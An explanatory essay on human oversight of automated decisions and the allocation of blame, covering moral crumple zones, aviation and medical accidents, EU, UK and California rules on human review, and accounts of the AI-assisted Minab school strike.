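*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator for a failure she had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. The aircraft also switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall (when the wings lose lift). One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it.

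The aircraft then made the mistake harder to correct. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

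French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors, the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the rules for certifying autopilots, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This one had not failed by that standard, which left only the pilots to blame.

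The pilots made a fatal error, and Elish accepts that they should have been able to recover. She objects that they received more blame than their share of control justified. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display wrongly indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. Press reports blamed the computer. They appeared nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when an operator is visible and the other causes are not yet known.

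### The case for a named decision-maker

A bank can retrain a model or switch it off, but the model can't apologise, lose its job or answer questions in court. Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold people accountable. A named analyst can explain her decision, and a customer who disagrees can argue with her. The analyst may also take more care if she knows she will have to explain herself.

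Sometimes the operator also deserves much of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. But Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original automatic brakes whenever that software was driving, and those brakes would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. It seems right to hold the driver partly responsible, but the criminal case left out the people who had decided how the brakes would work.

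Naming an analyst as responsible therefore doesn't have to excuse her managers. The more serious problem is that a name alone isn't enough for responsibility, explanation or appeal. An analyst who can only say that the score was high has not explained the decision. An appeal to a colleague with the same score and instructions will probably end the same way, and one Cigna patient won his appeal only when it reached an outside reviewer.

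### What the law requires of a reviewer

Four sets of rules define the human role in different ways.

| Rule | What a reviewer must be able to do | Is a routine signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Consider all the relevant information and change the decision, according to regulators | Perhaps on a literal reading, but regulators say no |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act, not yet applicable | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it | No |
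| The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Almost certainly not |
| California's privacy regulations | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | No |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan would meet that test, though a blocked purchase might not. Companies can still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

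The word "solely" creates a loophole. As Green points out, a company could have a person approve every decision and argue that the process is no longer fully automated. European regulators have tried to close the loophole with guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under that interpretation, the bank's blocks would still count as solely automated decisions if its clerk confirmed each one without reading it.

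The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which refused the applicant a loan. She wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender might not know how the score worked and the agency would have no duty to tell her.

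In Baum and Laux's terms, the lender's employee may have been a gate, since no refusal took effect without the lender. But they treat the legal meaning of "decision" as a separate question from the causal one. The judgment moves responsibility away from the person who acted last and towards the company that built the score, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. The court did not say how much influence is too much, or set a percentage. A lender that refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores is probably drawing strongly on the score, but at 600 the answer is much less clear.

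Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design systems classed as high-risk so that people can monitor them for faults, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is. She describes companies that dismissed senior staff, then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software. Such contractors would have the competence that Article 26 requires, but might not have the authority.

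A signature alone can't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person who can interrupt an automatic process may protect people better than one who must approve every case but does so without thinking. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet the requirements at every decision.

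These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, nobody can enforce Article 14 against a careless reviewer's employer. Even after the new dates, Article 14 won't cover the bank's payment screen, because the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

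**The UK** replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A reviewer who approves everything unread would probably not count as meaningfully involved. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it.

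The same Act reduced the consequences of failing the test. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

California gives the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who never reads the file doesn't count, nor does an analyst who studies it but can't release the payment. Companies that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027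 to comply with duties that include telling people about it beforehand. Most of this may not apply to the bank, because California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that federal financial privacy law covers.

None of the four rules sets a minimum time for a review. Some of the European guidance Green surveyed warns that decisions may count as automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. For the bank, planted frauds would be a better test than the rate of agreement, since even careful analysts will rarely disagree with a very accurate model.

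### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. He argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look safe. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want staff to override it regularly, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

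Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than telling judges to use discretion.

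Human oversight also gives an agency someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". By the chief's own account, the program was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, since they had chosen to put such a program into use. But if only one match in 25 is right, officers who know this have good reason to look for other evidence before an arrest. The chief's criticism could therefore be fair, though it leaves out his own decision to use the program.

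Green does not want governments simply to remove the human. He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the decision needs individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for judgment | Great need for judgment |
|---|---|---|
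| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or wholly automated | Human decides, with the algorithm only if tests show a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Human decides, with the algorithm only if tests show a benefit | Human alone |

Before relying on people to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to show that they can. Green suggests experiments with ordinary participants, then with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring after adoption, for example to check whether overrides differ by race. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the agency's report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

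Green may be too pessimistic about the people who oversee these systems. He acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners corrected some of their tool's errors, and the later Swedish trial found more cancers with a radiologist involved in every decision. These results weaken his general conclusion about oversight but support his demand for tests, because researchers in both places measured how people and software performed together.

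His preferred safeguard could fail in the same way as the one he criticises. A council might approve a long technical report that few members had read, and its vote would give the tool more legitimacy than a clerk's signature would. The approval can also become outdated when the vendor updates the model. Short experiments with ordinary participants may be weak evidence about staff who will use the tool for years.

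Waiting also has a drawback, because staff continue to decide without the tool while their agency gathers evidence, and they make mistakes too. Green's proposal is most convincing for decisions that can ruin someone's life, such as an arrest or the removal of a child, where an agency should be able to show that its safeguard works. But a person harmed by an approved system still needs someone who can reopen the case, so prior approval can't replace individual review.

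The AI Act adopts part of the idea. Once the postponed duties apply, public bodies and some companies will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it, and describe their plans for human oversight. They won't have to show by experiment that the oversight works.

### One person in two roles

Suppose the bank requires an analyst to confirm every block and also makes her responsible for reporting when the model goes wrong. Baum and Laux would say that she is both part of the decision process and its overseer. One person can hold both roles, but they conflict, because reporting that the model has been unreliable for a month would cast doubt on a month of her own approvals.

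Baum and Laux's preferred remedy is to divide oversight between levels. The analyst still reviews individual cases, a colleague who doesn't approve cases looks for patterns across thousands of them, and someone else checks that the whole process complies with the law. Where the bank can't avoid combining these roles, the system can show the analyst when her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

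Mitchell and colleagues point out that the combined role is normal with AI agents. A programmer who works alone has no colleague at another level. If she approves a destructive command, the record will show that she consented, regardless of what the prompt left out.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 deaths, most of them children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

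The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data to identify possible targets. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to find the most important targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but did not directly create targets.

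The most detailed public account of the decision comes from unnamed people familiar with the military's review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They said some US Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

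Other reports put more emphasis on human choices. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people rather than AI. Semafor adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it has already identified.

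These accounts can all be true. An outdated record could have entered Maven, Maven could have recommended the site, and people could have approved it without checking. "Human error" would then cover failures to correct the record, heed the warnings, keep enough specialists and question the recommendation. Different people may have been responsible for each. If the reports about warnings are accurate, the operators had some of the information they needed, so whoever chose to skip the checks would not be a mere scapegoat, though a junior officer who approved the site without seeing the warnings might be.

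Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes notes that this is his own assessment.

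Even if a human made the final decision, that settles very little about who is accountable. It would be true whether an officer studied recent photographs for an hour or approved a long list in a minute. A company that makes this point may be describing the process accurately while drawing attention away from the quality of its system's recommendation. Equally, a recommendation from Maven to strike the school would not show that the system caused the strike, since planners working by hand from the same outdated record might have chosen the same building.

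The Pentagon's investigation could answer some of these questions. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. More than 120 days after the attack, the Associated Press (2026) found that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Newsweek reported that it had released none by November 26. The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, what that person saw, how long the review took, or whether Claude's output had any influence. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 commentary, argues that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit or account publicly for such a strike.

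### What the record must contain

To assign responsibility after a bad decision, an investigator needs to reconstruct what the machine proposed and what the person could have done about it. For the bank, the record of one payment might look like this:

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Machine output | Fraud, 71%, with the model's version and the 50% cut-off | Whether the model or the cut-off was at fault |
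| What the analyst saw | The score, its three concepts and a note about a new phone | Whether she had the necessary facts |
| Time taken | 3 minutes, with 40 cases waiting | Whether she had a real chance to use them |
| Change made | Payment released instead of blocked | Whether the final output was hers or the model's |
| Reason | The customer had registered the phone at a branch that morning | Whether her judgment was reasonable |

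Suppose the payment turns out to be fraudulent because a criminal registered the phone with a stolen identity card. A record that contained only "released by analyst" would make her look responsible. The full record shows that she overruled the model for a sensible reason and that the fault probably lay in the branch's identity check.

When the analyst reviews a case, the bank has to save what she sees, because the customer's file may change afterwards. The record can show that a note was on her screen, but not that she read it. Her recorded reasons are less useful if she picks "reviewed and confirmed" from a menu every time. If the bank uses recorded review times to punish slow analysts, they will work faster and the records will be worse evidence.

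The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them will have to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since the Cigna patient won his appeal seven months after his test. The general duty also does not specifically require a log of how long a reviewer took or why she agreed.

The bank should also record who set the cut-off, each analyst's caseload and the rules on who may release a payment. If an analyst had 20 seconds for a case that needed three minutes, whoever set that time limit made part of the decision.
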